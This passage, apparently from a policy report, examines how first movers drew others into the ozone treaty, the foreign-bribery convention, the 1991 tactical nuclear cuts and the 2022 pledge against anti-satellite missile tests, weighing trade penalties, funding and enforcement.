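2. From 1993, developing-country members could not export these chemicals to non-parties. Industrial members could, but could no longer subtract such exports when they calculated their own consumption. The London amendment of 1990 replaced this arrangement with an export ban for all members.
3. Members had three years to draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals. The list took effect in May 1992 and included refrigerators, air conditioners in cars and buildings, sprays, fire extinguishers and insulation boards. Members that had not objected to it had a further year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties.
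4. Within five years, members had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 an expert panel advised that tests could not detect the chemicals in some products and would be very expensive for others. The members dropped the idea.
5. Members were to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making or using the chemicals. They also agreed not to provide new subsidies, aid or export credits for equipment that would help a non-party produce them.
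6. A non-party could escape the trade bans if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and it had submitted data to prove this.

The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Under the original export rule, countries could not subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would therefore count as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80, so each such sale would use up part of its allowance at home. That gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.

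The exemption in the sixth step let a country keep its trade by meeting the treaty's limits without joining it. It also helped defend the rules against charges of protectionism. De Anzizu (2023) explains in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that restrictions on non-parties should match those among members, since other countries could otherwise challenge them as discriminatory under world trade law.

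These rules reached further than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because almost every country bought refrigerators and many exporters used CFCs in their factories. The fourth step was the most serious threat to the largest of those exporters, but the members never carried it out.

### Time and money for developing countries

The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person. Until their own limits began, they could increase their use as long as they stayed below that ceiling. Because the ceiling was per person, it allowed populous countries a large total. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used up to roughly 330,000 tonnes a year, nearly as much as the European Community used in 1986.

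Few developing countries took up the offer. DeSombre notes that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined when negotiators were preparing for the London meeting. Forecasts at the time suggested that China and India alone would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. Growth in their use could undo much of the industrial countries' cuts.

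Governments of poorer countries replied that they had not caused the problem. In London they won the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals, for example when a refrigerator factory changes its equipment. The Fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. The United States had at first opposed the Fund because it feared that poorer countries would expect similar payments in other environmental treaties, and later treaties did include them.

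Seven industrial and seven developing countries run the Fund. If they can't agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

### Why China, South Korea and India joined

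The three most important holdouts joined within about a year of one another.

| | China | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | June 1991 | February 1992 | June 1992 |
| Use of CFCs and halons in 1986, weighted tonnes | 46,600 | 11,500 | 2,390 |
| Use in 1994, weighted tonnes | 90,900 | 13,100 | 7,000 |
| Supply without the treaty | Own production | Own production, growing fast | Own production |
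| Main concern | Money | Export markets | Money and technology |

(The tonnages weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy.)

#### Money for China and India

China and India made their own CFCs and had vast markets at home, so the ban on buying from members did not threaten their supply. DeSombre argues that they could have become the centre of a separate trading bloc, which would have given other countries another source of CFCs and a reason to stay out of the protocol. Both governments said they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

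The order of events supports the view that the Fund drew China and India into the Protocol. The trade rules and the ten-year delay had been on offer since 1987, and neither country had joined. China acceded a year after the London meeting created the Fund, and India followed a year later. India also worried about becoming dependent on foreign technology. Developing countries had asked for new technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms" but obtained only a promise of "fair and most favourable conditions", and industrial countries refused to make their companies license patents. India joined anyway, which suggests that money or trade mattered more to it than the technology dispute.

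The stated demands may have been partly a bargaining position, since a government that hopes for payment has every reason to say that nothing else will persuade it to join. The trade rules were also about to become stricter, with the product list due in 1992 and the general export ban in 1993. The $80 million set aside was small, about four cents for each of the two billion people in China and India. The promise to cover agreed costs in later years must have been worth far more than this first payment. Even so, nobody has shown that either country would have joined without the Fund.

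#### Export markets for South Korea

South Korea is the best case for the trade rules. It could probably have become self-sufficient in ozone-depleting chemicals, since its factories met 36 per cent of its needs in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. Early estimates put its cost of adapting well above anything it could expect from the Fund. Its use per person, about 0.28 kilograms in 1986, was also so close to the ceiling that it could not count on much room for growth inside the treaty. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and it depended on American and European customers.

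When South Korea acceded, the product list was still three months from taking effect, and the members had not decided whether to restrict goods made with CFCs. A company planning a new electronics plant could not assume that those goods would stay unrestricted. The possibility of exclusion seems to have been enough to prompt accession, even though the members never restricted electronics.

#### Cheaper substitutes

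By 1991 it was also becoming cheaper to do without CFCs. Electronics companies were turning to water-based cleaning or redesigning their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. One change at Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year. These alternatives must have made accession easier for South Korea, because its most exposed industry could adapt at low cost. In refrigeration CFCs were still cheaper, and Chinese and Indian use kept rising after both countries joined. Substitutes therefore explain the rapid phase-out in rich countries better than they explain why China and India joined when they did.

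#### The effect on everyone else

Countries with no CFC factories needed a supplier, and once China and India had joined, hardly any were left outside the treaty. Membership then spread quickly, as the tipping model predicts, reaching 163 by 1997 and including every state in the world by 2009. Brack's detailed 1996 study of the trade provisions concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members. The OECD thinks it impossible to say how much each inducement contributed overall, since the same governments faced all of them at once. In individual cases, though, money was probably necessary for China and India, and fear for its exports was probably decisive for South Korea. If India was the last state essential to the regime, the holdout gap was 14 years and three months.

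### Growth, smuggling and hidden production

The surge of production elsewhere that leaders feared most turned out to be modest. Between 1986 and 1994, use of CFCs and halons almost doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. In the OECD's table, the eight developing countries where use rose added a combined total of about 59,000 tonnes, while the United States, the European Community and Japan together cut their use by about 780,000 tonnes. Much of the growth came after the countries concerned had joined the treaty, which allowed it.

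Delay and payment together created a perverse incentive. A country could build new factories during its extra ten years, raise the level at which its consumption would later be frozen, and expect the Fund to pay for converting the factories. China tested this in 1996 by asking for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's committee ended such payments and required a recipient's total use to fall. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. In 2000, DeSombre feared that large producers could use their position to demand more money before they stopped production.

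Smuggling was a more visible problem. An American tax on the most common CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. The tax pushed industry towards substitutes but also made illegal supplies very profitable. Converting a car's air conditioner to a new gas cost between $200 and $800, so some garages bought cheap smuggled CFCs instead. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics among smuggled goods by value, and by industry estimates, up to a fifth of the CFCs in use came from the black market.

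Article 4, which restricted trade with non-members, could not stop the smuggling, because most of the smuggled CFCs came from member countries. Russia was still producing CFCs after its deadline, and developing countries could still produce them legally. Smugglers declared new CFCs as recycled ones, or claimed that cargoes were only passing through the United States and then unloaded them there. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for every import and export. DeSombre expected the smuggling to fade anyway as old cars and air conditioners wore out, and thought the tax had done far more good than the smuggling did harm.

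#### CFC-11 from eastern China

Developing countries were supposed to end CFC production by 2010. But in 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, to about 67,000 tonnes a year. Measurements pointed to eastern China, where the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, found makers of foam insulation using the gas illegally. The Chinese government then cracked down nationwide. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) reports that emissions had fallen to about 45,000 tonnes a year by 2019 and 2020. Over the whole episode, factories and foam released between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes more than expected.

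China had been a member for more than twenty years when the emissions rose, so the threat of exclusion from trade no longer applied to it in the same way. There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered the production, which makes the case quite unlike the Soviet biological weapons programme. Local firms broke the law because CFC-11 was cheaper. Outsiders could measure the emissions from thousands of kilometres away, and the government acted fairly quickly once they published their findings. However, detection took about six years from the start of the increase.

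### The Kigali Amendment and its delayed trade ban

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The European Union ordered cuts in its own HFCs in 2014. In 2016, the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85 per cent by the late 2040s. The Kigali Amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. As with earlier amendments, a country that has not ratified it counts as a non-party for the chemicals it covers.

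By 2014 every state had ratified the protocol and its first four amendments, so for a few years the rules on non-parties applied to no one. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, the Kigali Amendment gave them new significance. But negotiators delayed the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment until 1 January 2033, fourteen years after it took effect, whereas the original ban on CFC imports began after one year. The delay suits countries such as India, which need not freeze their HFC consumption until 2028. It also leaves the remaining outsiders free to buy HFCs until 2033.

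Most countries have joined without waiting for the ban. By 19 January 2024 the amendment had 156 members out of the protocol's 198, so at most about 40 countries should still have been outside it in 2026. The largest producers and consumers, including China, India and the United States, had ratified by the end of 2022. The Multilateral Fund pays for the change in developing countries, and the companies that sell the newest refrigerants gain from a shrinking supply of the old ones, much as DuPont did in the 1980s. Governments may also be acting early because they expect the ban.

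Joining has not yet brought down emissions. Global HFC emissions grew by 19 per cent between 2016 and 2020, before most developing countries had any limit to meet. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, were about eight times higher than expected in 2019 and 2020, despite pledges by companies and governments to destroy it. If most of the remaining outsiders ratify shortly before 2033, that will be good evidence that the trade ban persuaded them. If they ratify at a steady pace instead, that would suggest the reason was money, diplomacy or simple delay.

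## Foreign bribery law: twenty years before others followed

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of December 1977, the American ban on bribing foreign officials, grew out of the Watergate hearings. The hearings uncovered illegal company gifts to Nixon's re-election campaign, which led regulators to look into payments abroad. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) reports that more than 400 companies disclosed foreign payments under an amnesty. Lockheed, an aircraft maker that depended on federally guaranteed loans, had paid over $100 million to officials, including Japan's prime minister.

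Congress was thinking mainly of the Cold War. Senators feared that bribery scandals involving American companies brought down friendly governments and supported Soviet claims about capitalism. Bribes by German or French companies did not embarrass the United States in the same way, so it had a reason to act alone.

### What the Act forbade, and why rivals did not copy it

The Act bars giving anything of value to a foreign official, party or candidate to win or keep business. It applies to American citizens and companies, and to foreign companies with securities registered on American exchanges. Listed companies must also keep accurate books, so they cannot hide bribes in secret funds. Small payments to speed up routine government work remain legal.

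Several of America's competitors were in effect subsidising bribery. D'Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden among the countries that let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. With a 50 per cent tax on profits, a $1 million bribe would cost the company only $500,000. Some embassies helped companies find the right officials to pay. Copying the American law would have lost these countries contracts, and by waiting they could hope to win some that American companies lost. Sweden passed a law in 1977 that covered foreign officials, but its prosecutors could act only if the official's own country asked them to.

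Several senators expected the Act to make an international agreement easier to reach, and some legislators thought other countries might pass similar laws unprompted. Brandt predicts this overoptimism in a country that moves first.

### What the law cost American companies

In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines found that four indicators of American business activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without significantly reducing bribery, as one would expect if competitors took over the contracts and kept paying bribes.

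D'Souza objects that such studies cover only one exporting country and few importers, rely on rough measures of corruption, and often do not control for worldwide shocks such as the oil crisis of the 1970s. Oil money could have raised or lowered American sales in many bribe-prone countries regardless of the Act. An earlier study she cites found large losses mainly where the United States had no regional advantage.

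Other evidence comes from interested parties. In a 1981 government survey, more than 30 per cent of the companies doing business abroad said that American firms had lost business because of the ban on bribery. In 1998 the government said, in a text published by the US Department of Justice, that since mid-1994 it had learned of bribery allegations against foreign firms over about 180 contracts worth nearly $80 billion. American companies would not have won all of those contracts.

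Enforcement was so light that a large effect would be somewhat surprising. Brewster counts only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten highest fines averaged less than $10 million. She argues that successive administrations limited enforcement to keep business from turning against the law. Executives still risked prison and disgrace, which may have deterred many. But the United States practised less restraint than its statute implied, which made the long wait for other countries to follow easier to bear.

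Using trade between 143 exporters and 155 importers, D'Souza estimated that after the later adopters banned foreign bribery, their exports to more corrupt countries fell by 5.6 per cent relative to their exports to less corrupt ones. The comparison is between countries about as far apart in corruption as Croatia and Italy. The relative fall was 13.1 per cent for standardised goods, where a corrupt buyer can easily switch suppliers, and 3.3 per cent for specialised ones. Companies may have made up some of the loss elsewhere, but the later adopters had reason to fear losing business.

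### From the United Nations to the OECD

In the 1970s, American diplomats pushed hardest against foreign bribery at the UN's Economic and Social Council. The talks there failed because of Cold War politics and a dispute over whether all payments to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Countries in the world trade talks refused to treat corruption as a trade matter. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included a general principle against bribery in a 1976 declaration, but its members did not change their policies.

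American businesses kept asking for either repeal or a treaty. In 1988 Congress clarified the Act without lifting the ban and directed the President to seek an agreement among OECD countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Proposal on the Issue of Illicit Payments*. The OECD was a more promising forum than the United Nations because its members accounted for most of the world's exports and did not have to settle the quarrels that had divided the UN.

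Progress came only in the 1990s, for several reasons.

- Large American companies gave up hope of repeal and began lobbying for a worldwide ban. General Electric campaigned through the International Chamber of Commerce, much as DuPont had come to prefer international limits on CFCs to American ones alone.
- Bribery scandals at home made it awkward for European governments to defend bribery abroad.
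- Economists had once thought that bribes might help development by getting around bad officials. By 1996 the World Bank's president was calling corruption a "cancer". Transparency International, a new campaign group, worked closely with the American negotiator, Daniel Tarullo.

The OECD recommended in 1994 that its members act against foreign bribery, and in 1996 that they stop allowing tax deductions for such bribes. According to a report by the US Congress, the OECD adopted both recommendations at American urging.

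Britain, France, Germany and Japan still worried that whoever ratified a treaty first would lose contracts. The negotiators therefore agreed that it would take effect only after ratification by five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports. Theorists recommend this kind of minimum-participation clause. Governments signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention on 17 December 1997, and it entered into force on 15 February 1999. It requires each member to make foreign bribery a crime and to submit to regular reviews by the others.

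| Gap, counted from December 1977 | By legal commitment | By enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Response gap | 20 years, to the signing | About 27 years, to Germany's first completed case in 2005 |
| Treaty gap | 21 years 2 months | Does not apply |
| Holdout gap | Nearly 49 years and still open | Still open |

China, the world's largest exporter, and India remain outside the convention, so the holdout gap is open. Russia joined in 2012. China made foreign bribery a crime in 2011, and both China and India belong to the 2003 UN Convention against Corruption, which also requires a ban but has less demanding reviews.

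This case counts against the idea that other countries will respond quickly to a costly and durable first step. The Act imposed real costs, and Congress never came close to lifting the ban, yet no main rival matched it for two decades. Its greatest influence was indirect, by giving American companies a reason to want their competitors bound by the same rule.

### Prosecuting the rivals' companies

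Countries that refused to join faced no trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's, but the United States could apply pressure through the FCPA, which covers the many foreign companies that sell securities to American investors. In 1998 Congress extended the law to foreign companies and individuals who commit part of the offence on American territory.

Prosecutors rarely used this power before the convention. Brewster explains that they had struggled to collect evidence abroad, and that foreign governments had obstructed cases against their own companies. Once those governments accepted that foreign bribery was a crime, they found it harder to object and began to help. American authorities brought 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, and the ten highest fines averaged $484 million. A 2002 law against corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools, so the convention does not explain the whole increase.

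Foreign companies paid seven of those ten fines. Siemens, the German engineering group, agreed in 2008 to pay $800 million to American authorities and about the same amount in Germany. In 2011 foreign companies made up 41 per cent of those investigated but paid 72 per cent of the penalties, according to Arnold & Porter (2012).

The large cases came after the main rivals had signed the treaty, so they cannot have induced those countries to join. They could only have pressed members to enforce what they had promised. They also helped maintain American business support for the law, since American companies' competitors now faced the same prosecutors.

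Foreign governments have some reason to suspect favouritism. Cohen and Li (2021), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, found that the probability that the United States would act against foreign firms in a senator's state rose by 23 per cent before an election, but did not rise for comparable American firms.

### Whether American cases led other countries to enforce

In *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), Kaczmarek and Newman tested whether a country became more likely to bring its first case under its own bribery law after American prosecutors had acted against one of its companies. They used data on American cases and home enforcement among the convention's original OECD signatories from 1998 to 2008.

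*The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (Farrell 2012) quotes an estimate that a country's odds of bringing its first foreign bribery case were about twenty times greater after an American case, holding other factors constant. On that estimate, a country with a 2 per cent chance of bringing its first case in a given year would have a chance of about 30 per cent after American action. Kaczmarek and Newman suggest that American cases alert companies to the risk, help prosecutors win resources, and give opposition parties an issue. Britain and Germany both began enforcing their laws after American authorities opened cases against BAE and Daimler.

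However, those two countries also sell a lot to places where bribery is common, so both American and local prosecutors have more bribery to find. Acorn and Allen (2021, *Transnational Legal Spillover?*) repeated the analysis with official OECD records for 29 countries up to 2018, and the effect shrank at each step.

| Test | Change in likelihood of a home case after an American one |
|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman's original, first cases only | About 21 times |
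| Similar method with the newer records | 4.5 times |
| Later cases included | 2.9 times for a first case, no clear effect on later ones |
| Exports to corrupt countries also taken into account | No clear effect on first or later cases |

The final version that Acorn and Allen published in 2024 also found no evidence of a sustained effect. A country's exports to corrupt markets predicted its enforcement much better. But only 18 countries in their data brought a first case, so the estimates are imprecise. The last row is compatible with anything from a halving of the likelihood of a first case to a more than fourfold rise. American prosecutions may well have prompted some governments to begin enforcement, but there is little sign that they led governments to sustain it.

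By the end of 2008, only ten of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed a foreign bribery case. A decade later, eight still had not, including Mexico, Ireland and Portugal. Most major exporters had banned foreign bribery within a few years of the treaty, but a company's risk of punishment still depended heavily on US enforcement.

Enforcement also creates an opening for companies from countries outside the treaty. In *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) asked whether the convention increased bribery by these companies. They tested their theory mainly through its secondary predictions, using data from Vietnam, so the size of any worldwide increase remains uncertain.

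### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause of up to 180 days in FCPA enforcement and a review of existing cases. The aim given in the order's title was to "Further American Economic and National Security" (DLA Piper, *FCPA year in review*, 2026). Businesses had also complained about competitiveness in 1977, but by 2025 most of their main rivals were subject to bribery laws too.

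New guidelines ended the pause after four months. Miller & Chevalier (2026) list the factors that prosecutors must now consider: links to drug cartels and other international criminal groups, fair opportunities for American companies, national security, and the seriousness of the misconduct. Prosecutors could read the factor about American companies as a reason to focus on their foreign competitors, which would make the law look more like trade policy to other governments.

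Enforcement was "almost non-existent" in the first three quarters of 2025, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) reports that the government dropped some cases on the eve of trial and that the securities regulator appears to have disbanded its specialist unit. But prosecutors also won convictions at trial that year and indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years. In November a foreign-owned Guatemalan telephone company paid over $118 million to settle charges that it had bribed members of Guatemala's Congress, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

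Enforcement continued in 2026, but more narrowly. On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law against foreign officials demanding bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases may also expose the companies that dealt with those officials. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, still judges that the pause, staff cuts and reversals on sanctions have weakened both American enforcement and American leadership.

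### Can the regime survive without its first mover?

The legal commitments have survived so far. Congress has not repealed the FCPA, the United States still belongs to the convention, and the other members' laws do not depend on American policy. Companies also face the risk that a later administration might prosecute bribes paid during the pause.

Some members have tried to fill the gap. In March 2025 prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-corruption task force. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to uphold the rules without American involvement, but also obstacles to doing so. Other countries can also use the American method against American companies. Britain's Bribery Act covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain, and Law360's *Foreign countries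 have strong foundation to fill FCPA void* (2025) warns that wider jurisdiction abroad increases the risk for American firms. If a leader steps back from a rule after others have adopted it, its companies may still have to obey it.

The earlier statistics support two different forecasts. If American cases never had much lasting effect on enforcement elsewhere, as Acorn and Allen found, then a fall in American cases should not cause other countries to stop prosecuting. But if Brewster is right that most members relied on American prosecutors for enforcement, total enforcement will fall even if every other country carries on as before. Each government would also have more reason to be lenient with its own exporters if it believed Washington was favouring American ones.

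It is too early to tell which effect is larger, because foreign bribery cases take so long. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved cases in the autumn of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), but both investigations had been running for years. In the United States, a former aircraft-maintenance manager pleaded guilty that October to charges that prosecutors had announced in 2013. The number of investigations that Germany, France and Britain have opened since February 2025 would be a better measure than the cases they have recently closed.

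## Restraint without a treaty: tactical nuclear weapons and anti-satellite tests

The United States needed twenty years to turn its ban on foreign bribery into a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush thought he had far less time, because he feared for the safety of Soviet nuclear warheads. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Gorbachev had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. So he cut American weapons on his own authority and asked Moscow to take parallel steps. Moscow answered eight days later. The Biden administration took much the same approach in April 2022, when it gave up one kind of anti-satellite test, but Russia and China have not matched that pledge after more than four and a half years.

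### The exchange of autumn 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within 72 hours, but for a time it was unclear who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. Tactical weapons were the greatest worry, since thousands were spread across many places, some in republics that were about to become independent.

Bush announced his measures on television on 27 September, and Gorbachev replied the same way on 5 October. Bidgood and Revill list what each man promised.

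| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all | Destroy artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest |
| Air force tactical bombs | No cut | Store them if the United States does the same |
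| Strategic bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range land-based missiles | Take those due for scrapping under START off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for aircraft | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

The American cuts covered about 2,150 ground-launched warheads, most of them artillery shells, and took roughly 500 tactical weapons off ships. The Soviet cuts were probably several times larger, but nobody outside Moscow knew how many tactical warheads the Soviet Union had to begin with. Estimates for 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000.

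Bush said he would carry out his main cuts whatever Moscow did. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only Bush's proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became START II, required the Soviet Union to take part. The two governments announced a second round of cuts in January 1992, after Boris Yeltsin had replaced Gorbachev.

On the morning of the speech, James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev and apparently gave him a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev for his reaction and also called Yeltsin. Gorbachev had only a few hours' notice, less than he had given Reagan before his 1985 test halt. Moscow still took Bush more seriously than Washington had taken Gorbachev, so the amount of warning cannot explain the difference. Bush and Gorbachev's dealings with each other since 1985 probably mattered more.

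### Why the reply came so quickly

Relations had changed a great deal since Reagan's refusal. The two governments had worked together against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance in Europe, had dissolved in July 1991, so the Soviet army no longer held the front line where it had expected to use many of its tactical weapons.

Money was another reason. Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or some $263 million at the time. Bush also wanted savings because the US federal deficit had reached $200 billion.

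Neither country was in the middle of a build-up, unlike the United States in 1985. The Soviet Union apparently had no new strategic missiles or bombers in development, and the United States had already dropped plans to replace its tactical missiles and nuclear shells.

Gorbachev may not have shared Bush's fear of losing control of warheads, and Bidgood and Revill find no clear evidence that such a fear influenced his reply. But the Soviet military had started to remove tactical weapons from restive republics before Bush spoke, and by May 1992 all those outside Russia had been moved there. Moscow might well have withdrawn them without the American example.

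Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior officials doubted Bush's sincerity and had to be persuaded before the Soviet government replied. The government also considered scrapping all its nuclear bombers, until the defence minister, a former air force officer, objected.

This looks like an assurance game, and it gives less support to the idea that only a painful sacrifice persuades a rival. The US Navy already wanted nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, was more reluctant because his staff thought weapons based abroad reassured allies. Bush mostly gave up what his own armed forces could spare. Gorbachev still answered within days, presumably because he needed little convincing by then.

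### The price of having no inspections

No inspector ever counted the warheads. The United States finished dismantling its ground-launched tactical warheads in 2003. Russia has said it cut its tactical stockpile by three quarters, which could leave it with 3,000 warheads or 5,500, depending on which estimate of its 1991 stockpile is right.

In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully carried out its promises on ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. American officials believe that the Russian army still has nuclear warheads for short-range missiles, which Gorbachev promised to eliminate. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving tactical weapons into Belarus, three decades after the last ones left.

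The US government estimated in 2024 that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. The United States has about 200, all of them bombs. Even the higher Russian figure is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for 1991, so most of the reduction was real, although many of the old warheads would have reached the end of their service lives anyway.

Washington's larger loss may have been in bargaining power. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it told the president to seek talks on tactical weapons. Russia showed little interest, and the United States had few such weapons left to trade. An early mover in the ozone talks had a similar problem, because the treaty gave no credit for cuts already made.

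The United States is just as free to change its policy, because it has no treaty to withdraw from. In 2023 Congress ordered the Navy to have a new nuclear cruise missile ready by 2034. Putting the missile on attack submarines would reverse part of Bush's pledge.

### The anti-satellite pledge

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile that is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite without going into orbit itself. The collision shatters the satellite, and the fragments can circle the Earth for decades and damage anyone's spacecraft.

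The Soviet Union began destructive anti-satellite tests in 1968, using weapons that it first placed in orbit. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive tests of all kinds from 1968 to 2022. Four countries have destroyed satellites with direct-ascent missiles.

- The United States did so from a fighter aircraft in 1985, and in 2008 with a missile-defence interceptor that it had adapted for the purpose.
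- China's test of January 2007 left more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track. Over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.
- India destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019.
- Russia's test of November 2021 created more than 1,800 pieces. The International Space Station had to move out of the way of some of them the following June.

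The Russian test largely prompted the American announcement of 18 April 2022, in which the United States committed itself not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". As the Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out, the United States may still test such missiles as long as it does not hit a real satellite. It may also build them and fire them in a war. The pledge does not cover lasers, jammers or weapons that attack from orbit.

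The United States gave up very little. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and had announced no plan to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The foundation's statement, reproduced in SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), said the pledge made explicit what had been implicit policy for 14 years. The United States also had more to gain than most countries from a halt to tests, because its armed forces and economy depend heavily on satellites.

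### Who joined and who refused

Canada made the same commitment in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October (Arms Control Association, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). All 27 members of the European Union had joined by August 2023 (European Spaceflight, *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*, 2023). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States, and none of them had ever destroyed a satellite.

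In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* notes that Russia and China voted against the resolution. India abstained.

Russia and China called the resolution insufficient. They prefer a treaty against placing weapons in space, which they first proposed together in 2008. Every year since 2014, Russia has also proposed a UN resolution asking states to promise not to be the first to place weapons there. RIA Novosti (2026) reported that in October 2026 Russia proposed that governments make this promise legally binding. That same month, Russia and Belarus criticised Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, in a joint statement at the UN (summarised in Vesti, 2026).

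Each side would ban what worries it about the other. The American pledge covers missiles launched from Earth, which threaten the United States because it relies on satellites. The Russian and Chinese proposal covers weapons based in orbit, which the United States would need for Golden Dome, but not the ground-launched missiles that Russia and China have already tested. The United States and the European Community did much the same in the early ozone talks.

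In 2025 Italy suggested that governments consider making the American commitment legally binding. Sarah Erickson reports this in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study and sees it as a sign that other states now help to shape the idea. She also notes that only one UN resolution has endorsed the commitment, whereas Russia renews its own resolution every year and gained two more national pledges in 2025.

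#### The turn to weapons in orbit

By late 2026 the competition had moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In October a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), says it is not known whether the projectile hit. The test left no dangerous debris field, according to sources quoted in Trevithick and Altman's *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026). But the test is hard to reconcile with China's long-standing support for a treaty against weapons in orbit.

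The United States is moving in the same direction. It disclosed in September that it had weapons in orbit, and Trump responded to news of the Chinese test by saying, "We test weapons in space." The Air Force secretary has since confirmed this, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). Golden Dome may need thousands of armed satellites, and the Space Force hopes to hold a first test in 2028. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) examines reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor, the older kind of anti-satellite weapon.

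### What a pledge by states without the weapon can achieve

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. This is the best evidence from countries' behaviour that the pledge works, but it is weak. Countries carried out four such tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of five years without one would be about one in four. There were also no such tests for eleven years between 2008 and 2019, when no country had made the pledge.

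The pledge may do more to keep new countries from starting anti-satellite tests. Japan, for example, has ship-based interceptors of the same family as the one the United States used to destroy a satellite in 2008, so its promise rules out a real option. If a dozen states with missile defences each carried out one test, the debris could be worse than anything the four countries that have already tested are likely to add.

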